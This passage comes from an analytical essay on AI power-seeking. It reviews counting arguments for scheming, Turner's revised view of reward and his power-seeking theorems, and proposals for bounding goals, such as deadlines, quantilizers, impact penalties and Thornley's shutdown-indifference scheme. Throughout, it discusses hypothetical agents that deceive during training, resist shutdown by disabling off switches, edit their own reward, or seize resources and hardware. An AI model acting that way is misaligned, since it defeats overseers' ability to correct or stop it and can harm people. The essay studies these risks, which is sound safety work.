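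This is persuasive about the planner, but less so about agents in general. A commenter on the essay points out that we could describe a chess program as a huge table of moves, but we can predict its moves far more compactly by describing it as "trying to win". Carlsmith makes a similar point about people, who book flights to New York because they want to go there. Whether goals are fundamental may matter less than whether a system pursues them flexibly in new situations.

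### What to count

Several critics of the essay agree that training isn't a uniform draw over functions, but deny that anyone careful had said it was. Evan Hubinger, who had made counting arguments himself, replied in the discussion that the essay did not rebut his position, and that we should count the ways of *implementing* each function. Suppose a program has 1,000 bits of memory. A general rule for addition might take up 100 of them, leaving 900 bits that can be anything, so there are 2⁹⁰⁰ versions of the rule. A table of memorised answers that takes up 600 bits leaves only 400 free, so there are 2⁴⁰⁰ versions of the table. The rule therefore has 2⁵⁰⁰ times as many versions. This way of counting favours simple functions and predicts that networks will generalise.

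The parody then fails, but that doesn't mean the argument for scheming succeeds. Suppose that specifying an honest, helpful goal takes 60 bits. A schemer can have any goal, so it doesn't need those 60 bits, but it does need machinery for working out when to deceive. Schemers outnumber honest systems by 2⁴⁰ to 1 if that machinery takes 20 bits, but honest systems outnumber schemers by 2²⁰ to 1 if it takes 80. Nobody knows the real figures for a neural network, or whether bits are the right unit. One commenter argued that a highly capable agent would already have the planning machinery for other purposes, so deception would require little extra, but conceded that deception also takes more computation because the agent has to keep track of both the truth and its story. A defender of the corrected count admitted in the same discussion that they had no airtight mathematical argument that deception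 is likely.

Belrose and Pope's analogy has another weak point. A memoriser does well on the training data and badly elsewhere because it never learned the task, whereas a schemer has learned the task and pursues the same goal in training and afterwards. The evidence that networks generalise shows that their abilities carry over to new cases. It is less clear whether we can infer from it which goal an able system will carry over when several goals called for the same behaviour in training. CoinRun's agent, for example, kept its skill at running and jumping but went to the wrong place.

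Carlsmith also defends a looser version of the argument, on which there seem to be many ways to end up a schemer, so without further information the possibility deserves real weight. Suppose we know only that Bob ate out on Saturday in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. A Chinese restaurant seems a sensible guess. If we then learn that he spent another afternoon playing golf, although the city has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses, counting has failed once, but we haven't learned much about where he eats.

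Belrose and Pope had already answered that this looser argument would equally have predicted memorisation. That seems right, and it is a good reason to give such guesses little weight once better evidence is available. But rejecting a bad argument for expecting scheming doesn't justify their own conclusion that the probability of it arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1%. They offer some positive evidence, for example that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change only slightly when their inputs change slightly, while a schemer must change its behaviour sharply on a subtle cue. But they make these points briefly, and a figure as low as 0.1% needs much more support.

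They also write that deep learning is strongly biased towards networks that generalise as humans want, since otherwise it wouldn't be useful. A commenter objected that the biases of a learning algorithm can hardly depend on what humans want. Developers notice when a system generalises badly, collect more varied data and try again until it works, so deep learning's good record may partly reflect this correction. We can expect that record to continue where failures are easy to see and do little harm, but developers may not get a second try with an agent that misbehaves only when it has a chance at real power.

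### The weighting that training induces

All of this makes it more attractive to say, as a commenter on Gallow's draft did, that only training gives a non-arbitrary weighting of goals. That seems right as an account of what we want to know. If 3% of training runs of some kind produced agents that resist shutdown, we would care about that figure rather than the share of reshufflings. The same commenter thought it far from obvious that training's weighting favours dangerous goals.

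The claim is less useful to someone who has to make a forecast before the training runs. They must again judge which past systems are similar enough to count. Watching the system in training won't show which goal it has learned either, since all training-compatible goals lead to the same behaviour there. Someone has to put the trained system in situations where those goals would lead to different behaviour, as the experimenters did by moving the coin.

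There is also no single weighting of possible goals, because the same game and learning method can produce agents that pursue different things. Some agents trained on CoinRun ran to the end of the level instead of going for the coin. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay notes that randomising the coin's position in just a couple of percent of training episodes was enough to fix this.

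## How Turner revised the reading of the theorems

Turner, who led the work on the permutation theorems, now largely agrees with critics that we can't predict what training will produce by counting reward functions. He reached this view in stages. Between 2019 and 2022 he changed what the theorems claimed and assumed, and in 2022 he gave up the idea that a reward function describes what a trained system wants.

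### From "provably" to "often"

In December 2019, the title of Turner's early results described seeking power as "provably" instrumentally convergent. Shah and another researcher, Vanessa Kosoy, pointed out that Turner had misinterpreted one of the theorems, and that month he softened the claim in *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*. Later titles for the same work replaced "provably" with "often".

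Turner had hoped to prove that agents go to whichever states give them the most power. Shah suggested a counterexample with the same structure as the north and north-east example in the published paper. Going to trade school first keeps three careers open, while going straight to college leaves only two. But if each career is equally likely to suit you best, college is the better first step two-thirds of the time.

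The misinterpreted theorem was about how much each course of action contributes to a state's POWER. This contribution is the probability that the course is optimal, multiplied by its average reward when it is. When rewards are uniformly distributed, that average lies between 1/2 and 1. If one set of courses contributes six times as much POWER as another, it must therefore be optimal at least three times as often. This is correct, but calculating the contributions requires already knowing how often each course is optimal, so the theorem doesn't help predict what optimal agents do.

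Turner knew of no error in the proofs, and some of his examples still held for agents that care enough about the future. In his Tic-Tac-Toe example, one move keeps the game going and can lead to five final positions, while five other moves each end the game. If all ten final positions are equally likely to be the best, playing on has a 50% chance of being optimal, and each of the other moves has a 10% chance.

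These results still assumed that every state's reward came independently from the same distribution. Turner had made this assumption to exclude silly cases, such as a distribution in which only candy has reward. By July 2021 he had replaced it with the permutation argument. In *Environmental Structure Can Cause Instrumental Convergence*, Turner explained that the earlier results had described an observer who was maximally uncertain about the agent's objective. In the new results, the tendency to seek power came from the environment, which often contains many ways for power-seeking to be optimal and few ways for it not to be.

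The theorems now covered far more cases, including those where we know exactly which reward function the agent will optimise, but we couldn't learn more from them about any particular agent. Turner and colleagues accepted that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but thought it might be hard to find one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking. That may be true, but the theorems don't establish it.

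The 2022 paper with Tadepalli then replaced optimality with retargetability. By the final version, Turner had come to doubt the view of reward behind all this work. Turner and Tadepalli admit in a footnote that they use "reward function" somewhat loosely when they imply that it describes a trained agent's goals.

### What reward does to a network

The footnote cites Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). The essay is mainly about policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network directly so that rewarded actions become more likely. The simplest of these methods changes the network after each action by

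Δθ = α × R × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ is the network's parameters, Δθ is the change to them, α is a fixed step size, and R is the reward. π(a | s) is the probability the network gave to action a in situation s, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction of parameter change that raises that probability fastest. A reward of 2 therefore moves the parameters twice as far as a reward of 1. Reward determines how strongly training reinforces whatever produced the action, but the formula doesn't require the network to represent reward or want it.

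Turner imagines a person who presses a button to reward an AI each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The computations that lead to the reward are probably about rubbish, such as recognising it and picking it up, so the button reinforces these. If the AI later works out what the button does, it could press the button itself, but this would train it to press buttons, and the rubbish would stay on the floor. An AI that cares about clearing rubbish therefore has a reason not to press the button.

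Turner calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. He doesn't think training on reward is enough to produce one. When several goals lead to the same rewarded behaviour, as in CoinRun, he argues that training selects for each of them as strongly as for seeking reward. Similarly, evolution selected for passing on genes but produced people who care about many other things.

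Textbook proofs that some learning algorithms eventually find the optimal policy seem to contradict this, but they require the algorithm to explore thoroughly, and a real robot that tried every action would soon destroy itself. These algorithms keep a separate value estimate for each state and repeatedly pass the value of distant states back to their neighbours. If a drug on the other side of the world carried an enormous reward, such an algorithm would eventually send you there to take it, if it explored thoroughly.

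The theorems establish that, in certain environments, the optimal policy for most reward functions seeks power. To conclude that a system trained with some reward function will probably seek power, we must also assume that it will act optimally for that function even in situations it never met in training, such as its first chance to disable its off switch. Turner no longer accepts this assumption. If the milk robot's makers reward it whenever a customer presses "confirm", the optimal policy might be to seize the button and press it forever. But the robot may instead have learned to carry milk to people's doors, and a theorem about the optimal policy doesn't describe that robot.

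None of this shows that trained systems won't seek power, and part of Turner's argument depends on instrumental convergence. The rubbish-clearing AI avoids rewarding itself because doing so would change its goals. Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, adds that such an AI would probably want control of the button, so that nobody else could change its values either. It would then be seeking power for the sake of a goal it had learned, even though it doesn't care about reward.

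The writer gwern disputed how widely the argument applies, replying that reward *is* the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms, according to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on an online forum. Turner had acknowledged from the start that the choice of algorithm might matter, and in 2023 he added a note limiting the essay to methods that learn without a model of their environment.

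He has since withdrawn one of his supporting arguments. In 2022 he thought that a network early in training would not think about reward, so training could not reinforce such thoughts. But a language model has read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, and may also have picked up the idea that smart AI systems always pursue it. Turner now considers reward optimizers more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce them unprompted. He would consider himself wrong if a system trained in the standard way tried to influence its own reward signal and chose reward over the task more than 70% of the time in varied settings.

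Turner doesn't count a model that hard-codes the answers to a programming test as a reward optimizer, because it may just have learned to produce work that passes. His main experimental evidence is an Anthropic study in which researchers gradually led models towards editing their own reward function. The models edited it in far fewer than 1% of about 33,000 trials. The study dates from 2024, so it doesn't establish how more capable models would behave. If gwern is right about those models, changing what earns reward would change what they pursue, which would partly restore the link that Turner removed.

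### The exchange with Richard Ngo

Ngo had made a similar criticism of the theorems years earlier, in a comment thread where Turner claimed that most reward functions lead to agents with strong convergent instrumental goals. Ngo thought this depended on where training starts. A highly intelligent planner with no goals will probably develop them if it is trained on a random reward function. But a randomly initialised network trained the same way will probably get stuck early and never form the concept of a goal. Developers also control which rewards a system receives as it develops from a random network into an intelligent planner.

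He also objected to studying optimal policies at all. The optimal human, judged by reproductive success, might be born knowing almost everything, and we can't learn about real people from that. Ngo knew hardly anything about the optimal way to play the video game StarCraft, but could still predict that AlphaStar, an AI system that plays it well, would not take over the world. In his view, an optimal policy is a cheat sheet with the right answer for every situation, and skill is a different thing that happens to look similar in very simple cases.

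Turner defended optimality as a simplified starting point for analyzing realistic agents, and argued that it could at least rule out some behavior. He couldn't say how Garry Kasparov would open a chess game, but he was sure Kasparov wouldn't let him force checkmate in two moves. Similarly, if avoiding shutdown serves most goals better, and people can see this, a superintelligent agent can see it too.

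Ngo answered that the goals agents might learn are very different from the space of reward functions. Perhaps neural networks readily learn to follow rules and rarely learn to plan towards outcomes. Training on almost any reward function could then produce agents that score well without developing convergent instrumental goals. The Kasparov argument doesn't answer this objection, because it rests on the assumption that the agent is trying to win. Turner agreed that the difference between rewards and goals was important, but remained highly sceptical that his idealised theory made anyone's reasoning worse.

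Turner later returned to the thread and conceded that Ngo had been right to call thinking about optimal policies misguided. He wrote that failing to listen had been a serious error that made his own work much less impactful. He still thought the theorems revealed something interesting about agents that plan with an internal utility function over their own model of the world, rather than about optimal policies for a reward function.

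Retargetability answers only part of Ngo's criticism. It lets a theorem cover imperfect agents, not just optimal ones, but it doesn't explain how changing the reward changes an agent's goals.

### What Turner kept and what he disowned

When Turner announced the 2022 paper online, he wrote that it made the mistake about reward less strongly than the 2021 paper, which had made it very strongly. This was partly because he had noticed the problem and edited the newer paper. He was proud of the mathematics and thought the results were informative about systems that choose by consequences, such as how many diamonds or paperclips a decision leads to. But he thought the usual worries about utility maximisation were subtly misguided, and he feared that publicising the result would reinforce them.

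He also added disclaimers to the earlier work. The online introduction to the 2021 paper now opens with a warning that treating reward functions as specifying goals can seriously damage a reader's understanding of AI. The paper's wording also changed. In the published abstract, agents seek power in pursuit of "the objectives we specify for them", while a later text has "their objectives".

In October 2024, Turner wrote that he sometimes fantasised about retracting the 2021 paper, so that it would stop misleading people into thinking optimal policies help forecast power-seeking in trained systems. He was speaking for himself, not for his four co-authors, who included Shah. He objected to how people apply the theorems, and said he was still proud of the 281 theorems he had proved for his doctoral thesis.

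The theorems may still apply to a system that contains a planner with a utility function of its own. Swapping the values the planner gives to different outcomes would redirect it, just as swapping rewards redirects an optimal agent. Applied this way, the theorems are about the goals a system actually has, but they are harder to use because, although a developer can list the reward functions a company might choose, nobody can yet list the utility functions that training on them might produce, or say how likely each one is.

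Turner doubts that a single utility function is the right description of a trained system's motivations. In 2022 he and Pope developed *shard theory*, the view that people and trained systems have many separate motivations that different situations activate. For example, you probably care more about a friend when you can see them, because you learned most of your concern for people in their presence. If trained systems are like this, a theorem about one fixed goal might apply to them only in some situations.

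In September 2024, Turner said he was no longer very pessimistic about technical alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend. Most of the risk he still saw came from misuse. His second thoughts about the theorems were only part of the reason for this change, since he has also written that language models follow instructions far more readily than he had expected. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), he still worries about people building AI agents and telling them to carry out large-scale projects. But he finds no good evidence that future language models would threaten humanity's existence unless someone gave them such a task.

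### Counting plans instead of goals

One response is to count plans instead of goals. Rob Bensinger has argued that a plan picked at random from all those that would achieve something extremely ambitious, such as a fast computer emulation of a human brain, would very probably kill everyone if carried out. Others have concluded that instrumental convergence is "a fact about reality" and doesn't depend on AI psychology.

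Turner rejected that conclusion in January 2026, in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*. He points out that the argument is about what he calls *success-conditioned convergence*, in which "most" refers to the plans that would achieve a given goal, rather than instrumental convergence, in which "most" refers to goals. It also requires a weighting of successful plans by how likely an AI is to think of and choose them.

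According to Turner, the environment determines how much less likely a safe plan is to succeed than a dangerous one. Suppose the most reliable way to build the emulation works 90% of the time but kills people, and the best harmless way works 80% of the time. Whether an AI accepts the ten-point lower chance of success depends on the AI, and one that is averse to killing would. Turner allows that training hard for success might produce systems that choose dangerous plans, but that is a claim about the effects of training.

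A commenter replied with an example from physics. If you close an open sliding door between two equal containers of gas, you will almost never trap more than 55% of the particles on one side, because so few arrangements are that lopsided. Someone could in principle open and shut the door fast enough to let particles through in only one direction, but the rarity of lopsided arrangements still explains why you will fail. The commenter suggested, without taking a firm position, that counting programs might similarly explain why an AI that built the emulation would kill people, even though a safer AI is possible.

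This is a fair objection to any claim that counts are worthless whenever we can imagine an exception. But the count works for gas because we know that the particles scatter without regard to which side they end up on. Developers choose data and rewards to make some plans more likely than others, so a count of programs is a much weaker guide to what their systems will do. How much weaker depends on how well those choices work.

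## Ways a goal can be bounded

Developers choose data and rewards for particular jobs, and most jobs end. Many critics of the power-seeking argument therefore expect trained systems to have *bounded goals*, meaning goals limited in time, scope, amount or permitted means. These limits differ widely in how much they reduce the incentive to gain power, and some barely reduce it.

### Five kinds of limit

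| Limit | A milk robot with that limit | Effect on the incentive to gain power |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Get as much milk as possible by six o'clock | Power is worthless if it comes too late to use before six |
| Place or domain | Keep this one kitchen stocked for as long as possible | Small, because supplies for the kitchen can come from anywhere |
| Amount | Get one quart, with no credit for more | Extra resources stop helping once the quart is certain |
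| Effort or side effects | Get milk, minus a penalty for energy used or things disturbed | Power has to be worth more than the penalty for getting it |
| Permitted means | Get as much milk as possible without stealing | Some routes to power are closed, but power is still useful |

A goal can be bounded in one of these respects and open-ended in another. The robot that looks after one kitchen has no deadline, so it has reason to care about the dairy supply decades from now. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) recounts a conversation around 1990 in which the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky anticipated Omohundro's chess robot. Minsky described an agent whose only goal is to play the best possible game of chess, yet which has reason to turn every resource it can reach into chess-playing machinery. The goal concerns a single chessboard, but nothing limits how much the agent could use to pursue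 it. Similarly, in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, an agent whose goal concerned a single region harvested the others.

A goal can also have a short deadline but no limit on amount. Drexler imagines a system with full access to the internet whose goal is to move as much money as possible into certain accounts. It could bet that a share price will fall, then make it fall by manipulating the news or crashing a power grid. A midnight deadline wouldn't make this system safe, because it could do all of that in an afternoon.

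Limiting the amount looks more promising, since a robot that has its quart has no use for a second one. More resources might still make the first quart more certain, though.

### How long power takes to pay off

Suppose an agent earns 1 unit of utility per step. It can instead spend k steps earning nothing while it gains power, and then earn 2 units per step. If it has a fixed deadline of T steps, it earns T units by carrying on as it is and 2(T − k) units by gaining power first. Gaining power gives it more utility only if T is greater than 2k. If gaining power takes 10 steps, an agent with 20 steps or fewer has no reason to do it.

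Suppose there is no deadline, but the agent discounts later utility by a factor of γ per step. Carrying on earns 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). Gaining power doubles this stream but delays it by k steps, so it earns 2γᵏ/(1 − γ). Gaining power therefore earns more only if γᵏ is greater than one half. For k = 10, γ must be above about 0.933.

The same calculation works for larger gains. If power multiplies the agent's earnings by m, the deadline must exceed mk/(m − 1), or γᵏ must exceed 1/m:

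| Steps needed to gain power | Deadline must exceed, if earnings double | γ must exceed, if earnings double | Deadline must exceed, if earnings rise 100-fold | γ must exceed, if earnings rise 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.01 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.933 | 10.1 | 0.631 |
| 100 | 200 | 0.993 | 101 | 0.955 |

The faster an agent can gain power, the shorter the horizon at which seeking it is worthwhile. If gaining power takes 10 steps instead of 100, the required deadline falls from 200 steps to 20. Larger gains also shorten the horizon, but if gaining power takes k steps, a deadline of k steps or fewer makes seeking it not worthwhile however large the gain is. Discounting never does this, because a large enough gain outweighs the discounting at any discount factor γ above zero. A "short-sighted" agent can therefore be one that has a deadline or one that discounts heavily,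 and a real deadline is safer.

In a later essay on how to prevent AI systems from seizing power, Carlsmith gives the example of a coding task due in ten minutes. Extra computing power might help, but the system may not have time to get it by hacking. Carlsmith adds that the time horizon needed for power-seeking to be worthwhile depends on how fast a system can gain power and use it. Suppose a route to power takes 600 actions and then doubles the agent's earnings. At one action per second, the route is worthwhile only if the agent has more than 20 minutes. An agent 100 times as fast needs only 12 seconds, so a ten-minute limit is safe only for the slower agent.

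Developers can try to shorten horizons through training. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes *myopic training*, which never adjusts a system based on outcomes beyond a set horizon, so it doesn't reward elaborate long-term plans. The report cites experiments by Farquhar and colleagues in which myopic training and feedback from an overseer together prevented language-model agents from learning multi-step tricks for getting undeserved reward. Such training may not produce goals that are equally short, however. It also suits short tasks better than long ones. Carlsmith thinks many useful tasks are short and sees no strong commercial case for unlimited horizons, but people will also want help with growing a company over five years or managing a pension.

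### Limits on the goal and limits on the means

A limit on the goal can remove the reason for wanting power, whereas a limit on the means only rules out some ways of getting it. Suppose someone legally offers the milk robot a large dairy company for free. The robot gains nothing by accepting if it wanted one quart and already has it, but it should accept at once if it wants as much milk as possible and refuses to steal.

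Carlsmith draws a similar distinction between the "pay-out", the power an agent ends up with, and the "path", what it must do to get there. In one example, an employee could hack her company's payment system for about $10 million and then go on the run. She might decline because she would have no great use for the money on the run, or because she objects to lying and stealing. If she objects only to the lying and stealing, an honest route to the same money would still tempt her.

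Limits on the means an agent may use get weaker as it finds more routes to power. Suppose each route has a 90% chance of breaking one of the agent's rules, independently of the others. The chance that the rules permit a single route is then 10%, but the chance that they permit at least one of 50 routes is about 99.5%. Carlsmith expects a system that could take over the world easily, in many different ways, to find one that its inhibitions allow.

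A rule against gaining power or resisting shutdown is meant to block every route to either, but it is hard to specify what the rule covers. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, points out that an assistant is resisting shutdown if it manipulates its user into leaving it on, but not if the user leaves it on because it does good work. This difference depends on what people want, so a system has to learn quite a lot about human preferences to follow the rule. Rules are still useful when a system has few ways to gain power or resist shutdown. Carlsmith notes that societies prevent crime partly by making it difficult and partly by teaching children that it is wrong.

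### Task-limited services

Drexler proposes building advanced AI as a large collection of services instead of one general agent. Each service does a job of limited scope and duration, such as translating a sentence. Other services develop better translation software and choose, supply and monitor the translators.

Drexler uses the orthogonality thesis to limit the scope of instrumental convergence, since the thesis allows a superintelligent system to have the goal of translating one sentence. Such a system would waste effort by gathering resources for the long term, and developers who train for efficiency can remove that behaviour and even the planning behind it. A good translator still has to know about sport, chemistry and human motives, but it uses this knowledge only to turn one text into another.

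The main objection is that services with limited tasks can combine into a system with no limit. A company could have one service propose business plans, another carry them out, and a third check the profits and ask for the next plan. Each job might take a minute, but the loop would never end. Carlsmith thinks that dividing agents into modules may make them safer, but applies the same power-seeking analysis to any agent assembled from modules. Drexler recognises part of the problem, which is that a world full of AI services would tend to accumulate resources and better technology, much as an economy does without having a will of its own. Drexler also calls for more study of how to keep agent-like behaviour from emerging.

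Drexler also holds that essentially all practical tasks are or can be limited. That is plausible for individual tasks, but it doesn't follow that companies will build systems that stop after each one. According to Carlsmith, AI companies are trying to build good assistants and employees, which have to plan and act over longer periods.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed limiting how hard a system optimises. A *quantilizer* starts with a base distribution of actions, such as how likely a person is to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top share q (the best 10% if q = 0.1), keeping the base distribution's relative weights.

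A quantilizer can make no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If a person sent out for milk would try to take over the dairy industry once in a billion errands, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would try it at most once in 100 million. The same reasoning limits harm that the utility function leaves out. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reports that Taylor showed the expected harm is at most 10 times that of the base distribution when q is 0.1, and at most 100 times when q is 0.01. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to taking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple. Someone who searched for the most extreme apple might be much more likely to pick the rotten one.

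A quantilizer's protection comes entirely from its base distribution. If that distribution treated every possible final outcome alike, the quantilizer would have the same problem as the satisficer that picks at random from all acceptable outcomes. A quantilizer limits how the agent chooses, so its utility function can be open-ended. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* examines quantilizers, among other decision rules, for retargetability.

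*Embedded Agency* asks where a trustworthy base distribution would come from. Records of human behaviour could supply one for fetching milk, but they are less helpful for work nobody has managed to do. If a scientist would find a cure for some disease once in a million attempts, the same limit that makes the quantilizer's disasters rare would let it find the cure at most once in 100,000.

Quantilizers are less safe when they make repeated choices. If a quantilizer with q = 0.1 makes a new choice at each of ten steps, the probability of a particular ten-step plan can rise by a factor of 10 at every step, or 10 billion in total. A plan that a person would follow once in a trillion attempts could then occur once in a hundred. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions, with the added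 assumption that costs are independent, and shows that computing the resulting policy is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation.

According to Google DeepMind's report, weaker optimisation in general would probably cause a large loss of performance, because it limits all of an agent's planning, both useful and harmful.

### Penalties for side effects

Another approach lets the agent optimise fully but subtracts a penalty from its score for each change it makes to the world. Stuart Armstrong has worked on "low-impact" AI of this kind. Turner has proposed penalising changes in how well the agent could achieve various other goals, which comes close to penalising POWER itself.

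How well a penalty on side effects works depends on the goal. Suppose fetching milk from the shop succeeds 95% of the time and causes 2 units of side effects, while taking over the dairy industry causes 500. For a robot that values one quart at 1 and further quarts at nothing, the takeover only raises the chance of success to 99%. Any penalty between about 0.0001 and 0.47 per unit makes the errand the robot's best option, so the designers don't need to set it precisely.

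Now suppose the robot values every quart at 1 and a takeover would bring in 10,000 quarts. The robot prefers the takeover to the errand if the penalty is below 20 per unit, and it stays at home if the penalty is above 20. No setting gets it to run the errand, so the penalty works well only for the robot whose goal was already limited.

The main objection is that somebody has to define side effects. A trip to the shop wears down the robot's tyres, disturbs the air and leaves one quart fewer for the next customer. If all changes count equally, trivial ones may outweigh the important ones. Drexler suggests using models of human approval, learned from text and video, to work out which changes people consider significant. That may well be practical, but the limit then works only as well as the system understands what people care about, and part of the limit's appeal was that it seemed to require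 less of that understanding.

### Indifference to when shutdown comes

Thornley proposes training agents to have *preferences only between same-length trajectories* (POST). This is meant to remove the incentive to resist shutdown without shortening an agent's horizon or capping its ambitions. A trajectory is roughly one possible life of the agent, ending when people shut it down. Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers one option to another if it always picks the first, and lacks a preference if it picks between them at random.

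Thornley illustrates the idea with ice cream flavours. You might pick at random between pistachio and mint, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always choose mint with chips over plain mint. A POST-agent similarly has no preference between a short life and a long one, but unlike with ice cream, no improvement to either, however large, would make it prefer one to the other.

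Thornley proves that POST, together with some further conditions, leads an agent to maximise expected utility while ignoring how its actions change the probabilities of different lifespans. It acts as you might if you were certain you couldn't affect when you would die. The agent would still save money, as you would. In one of Thornley's examples, it can add $1 to its user's account now, or add nothing now and $3 at the next step if it is still running. If it gives the two possible lifespans equal weight, adding $1 now scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so it invests.

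Much of the case for acquiring resources therefore still holds under the proposal. Thornley gives the example of a badly trained POST-agent that wants as many paperclips as possible in a life of any given length. This agent could still have reason to acquire factories, but it wouldn't give up any paperclips to stay switched on.

An agent that compares its options separately for each possible lifespan, ignoring how its choice affects how long it lasts, would take too little care to stay in operation. Suppose it can earn its user $1 by working or $2 by stealing, and will earn another $100 if it is still running at the next step. It has a 99% chance of still running if it works and a 1% chance if it steals. Stealing brings in a dollar more at either lifespan, so the agent steals. But the expected total is only $3 for stealing, compared with $100 for working. Thornley replies that people can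 shut this agent down and retrain it to dislike stealing, because it won't resist.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that this kind of indifference carries a high "safety tax", meaning a loss of performance in exchange for safety. Thorstad discusses experiments in which Cullen and colleagues trained agents to collect coins in simple grid worlds, where pressing a button makes the game longer. The agents collect coins efficiently whatever the game's length, but choose the length more or less at random. If a short game offers 1 coin and a long one 100, such an agent averages 50.5, while an ordinary agent presses the button and gets 100. The loss has no upper limit, because it grows with the number of coins the longer game offers.

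Thornley expects deployed agents to face different choices, in which every option leaves some chance of each lifespan, so they would ignore those chances instead of choosing a lifespan at random. This answers the coin example but not the general complaint, since the agent that steals gives up $97 of an expected $100. Whether such losses are worth accepting depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown otherwise, and Thorstad thinks the case for expecting catastrophic resistance is weak.

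The proposal also has a loophole, which Thornley calls "managing the news". Suppose an agent may soon learn that it could earn an extra $3, but people will probably shut it down before it can. It could build a second robot in advance that prevents the shutdown only if the $3 turns out to be available. The agent would then earn the $3 in a larger share of the cases where it has a long life. In Thornley's example, this raises the average for long lives from $2.50 to $3.33 and leaves the average for short lives at $2. If the two lifespans count equally, the agent will build the robot if doing so costs less than about 42 cents. Thornley expects such schemes usually to take more resources than they are worth to the agent. When they take few resources, the agent wouldn't spend more to hide them, so people would probably notice in time to switch it off.

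## Limited tasks that still reward resources and resistance

A robot whose only goal is to fetch one quart of milk might still fail, so anything that makes failure less likely, such as a spare battery or a disabled off switch, raises its expected utility. Bostrom, Soares, Minsky and the computer scientist Stuart Russell have each described an agent whose task has a clear end but that still has reason to gather resources or resist interference. Their examples depend on assumptions about what counts as success and what other goals the agent has.

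### Raising the probability of success

In the Disney film *Fantasia*, Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom keeps fetching water long after the cauldron overflows. *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (Soares, 2017) treats the broom as a program that looks for actions with a high expected score. Suppose the score is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't. Filling a second cauldron wouldn't raise the score, so the goal looks limited.

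With a score like this, however, the expected score is just the probability that the cauldron is full. Soares points out that a broom that is 99.9% sure of success and has resources to spare will always try to use them to become a little surer. Mickey didn't want the broom to try too hard, but he left that out of the score, along with everything else he cares about, such as a dry floor.

Interference also makes success less likely. Russell's example is a robot that fetches coffee, and he summarized the problem in Scientific American in 2016 by saying that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. If there is any chance that someone will switch the robot off on the way, disabling the switch makes the coffee more likely to arrive, even if the robot doesn't fear shutdown or want to exist.

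Both examples assume that the agent ranks its options only by their probability of success. Such an agent would flood the workshop to raise that probability by one in a billion. If the broom gives even slight weight to keeping the floor dry, it will stop when the damage from another pail outweighs the increase in its probability of success.

A modest goal for a whole system may also fail to limit its parts. Soares mentions that subprocesses with their own objectives, such as making the best use of memory, could act like resourceful open-ended agents even though the main task is small.

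### Checking that the task is done

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considers an agent that must make exactly one million paperclips. It has no reason to keep making them forever, because a million and one would be a failure. But its sensors and counting are fallible, so it can never be completely certain that it has made a million. It therefore recounts the paperclips, inspects each one against the specification, and builds more computing power to search for mistakes in its reasoning. Soares's broom can't be certain that it has finished either, because the cauldron might have a leak, or "full" might mean that the water has to be slightly above the brim.

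The example assumes that success depends on the true number of paperclips rather than on passing an inspection, and again that nothing else matters to the agent. The second assumption is much harder to satisfy than it sounds. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the count is wrong, and each further check finds and corrects nine out of ten remaining mistakes. The first check raises the probability of success by 0.9 percentage points, the next by 0.09 and the one after that by 0.009. An agent that sees no downside to checking will keep checking forever. If it treats each check as a loss equal to one ten-thousandth of the value of success, it stops after two checks. If the loss is a thousand times smaller, it stops after five.

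Gains in certainty therefore soon become too small to justify even very small downsides. This is a strong reply to the idea that an agent would keep checking a finished task forever. But this limit protects people only if the agent counts harm to them as a downside. An agent that cared about its electricity bill but not about people would stop when electricity became too expensive, and by then it might already have done a lot of damage.

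### Keeping the task done

If the broom's goal is for the cauldron to *stay* full, it has to fill the cauldron and then keep anyone from emptying it. Mickey is the person most likely to empty it, because he might want to use the water.

The value of protection depends mostly on how long the result has to last. Suppose there is a 1% chance each day that someone empties the cauldron, and a guard would reduce it to 0.1%. Over one day, the guard raises the probability of success from 99% to 99.9%. Over a year, the guard raises it from under 3% to about 69%, a large gain even though the task is only to keep a cauldron full.

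This example depends on the goal being about a lasting state of affairs. If the broom's goal is only for the cauldron to be full at noon, nobody can reverse its success afterwards. The broom might still have reason to check whether the cauldron was full, but it has no reason to guard it. But many ordinary jobs involve maintaining a lasting state, such as keeping a website running or a warehouse stocked, and rewording the instruction to refer to a single moment would defeat the purpose of the job.

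### The Riemann hypothesis

A task can also have a definite end that is extremely hard to reach. *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, a wiki entry on the online forum LessWrong, describes an AI asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture from 1859. The AI turns all the matter in the solar system into computing hardware and exterminates humanity in the process. The entry tentatively attributes the idea to Minsky, who is usually credited with a version in which the machine takes over only the Earth.

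Extra computing power might greatly improve the machine's chances here, unlike the extra checks on the paperclips. The example assumes this, and also that the machine could seize the hardware without much risk of failure and that only the proof counts. A demand for speed can make extra resources useful on an easier task too. In Russell's cancer scenario, which Thorstad put to GPT-4o, the system gives everyone tumours because that is the fastest way to test possible cures. More resources would bring a cure sooner, even if one were certain to come eventually.

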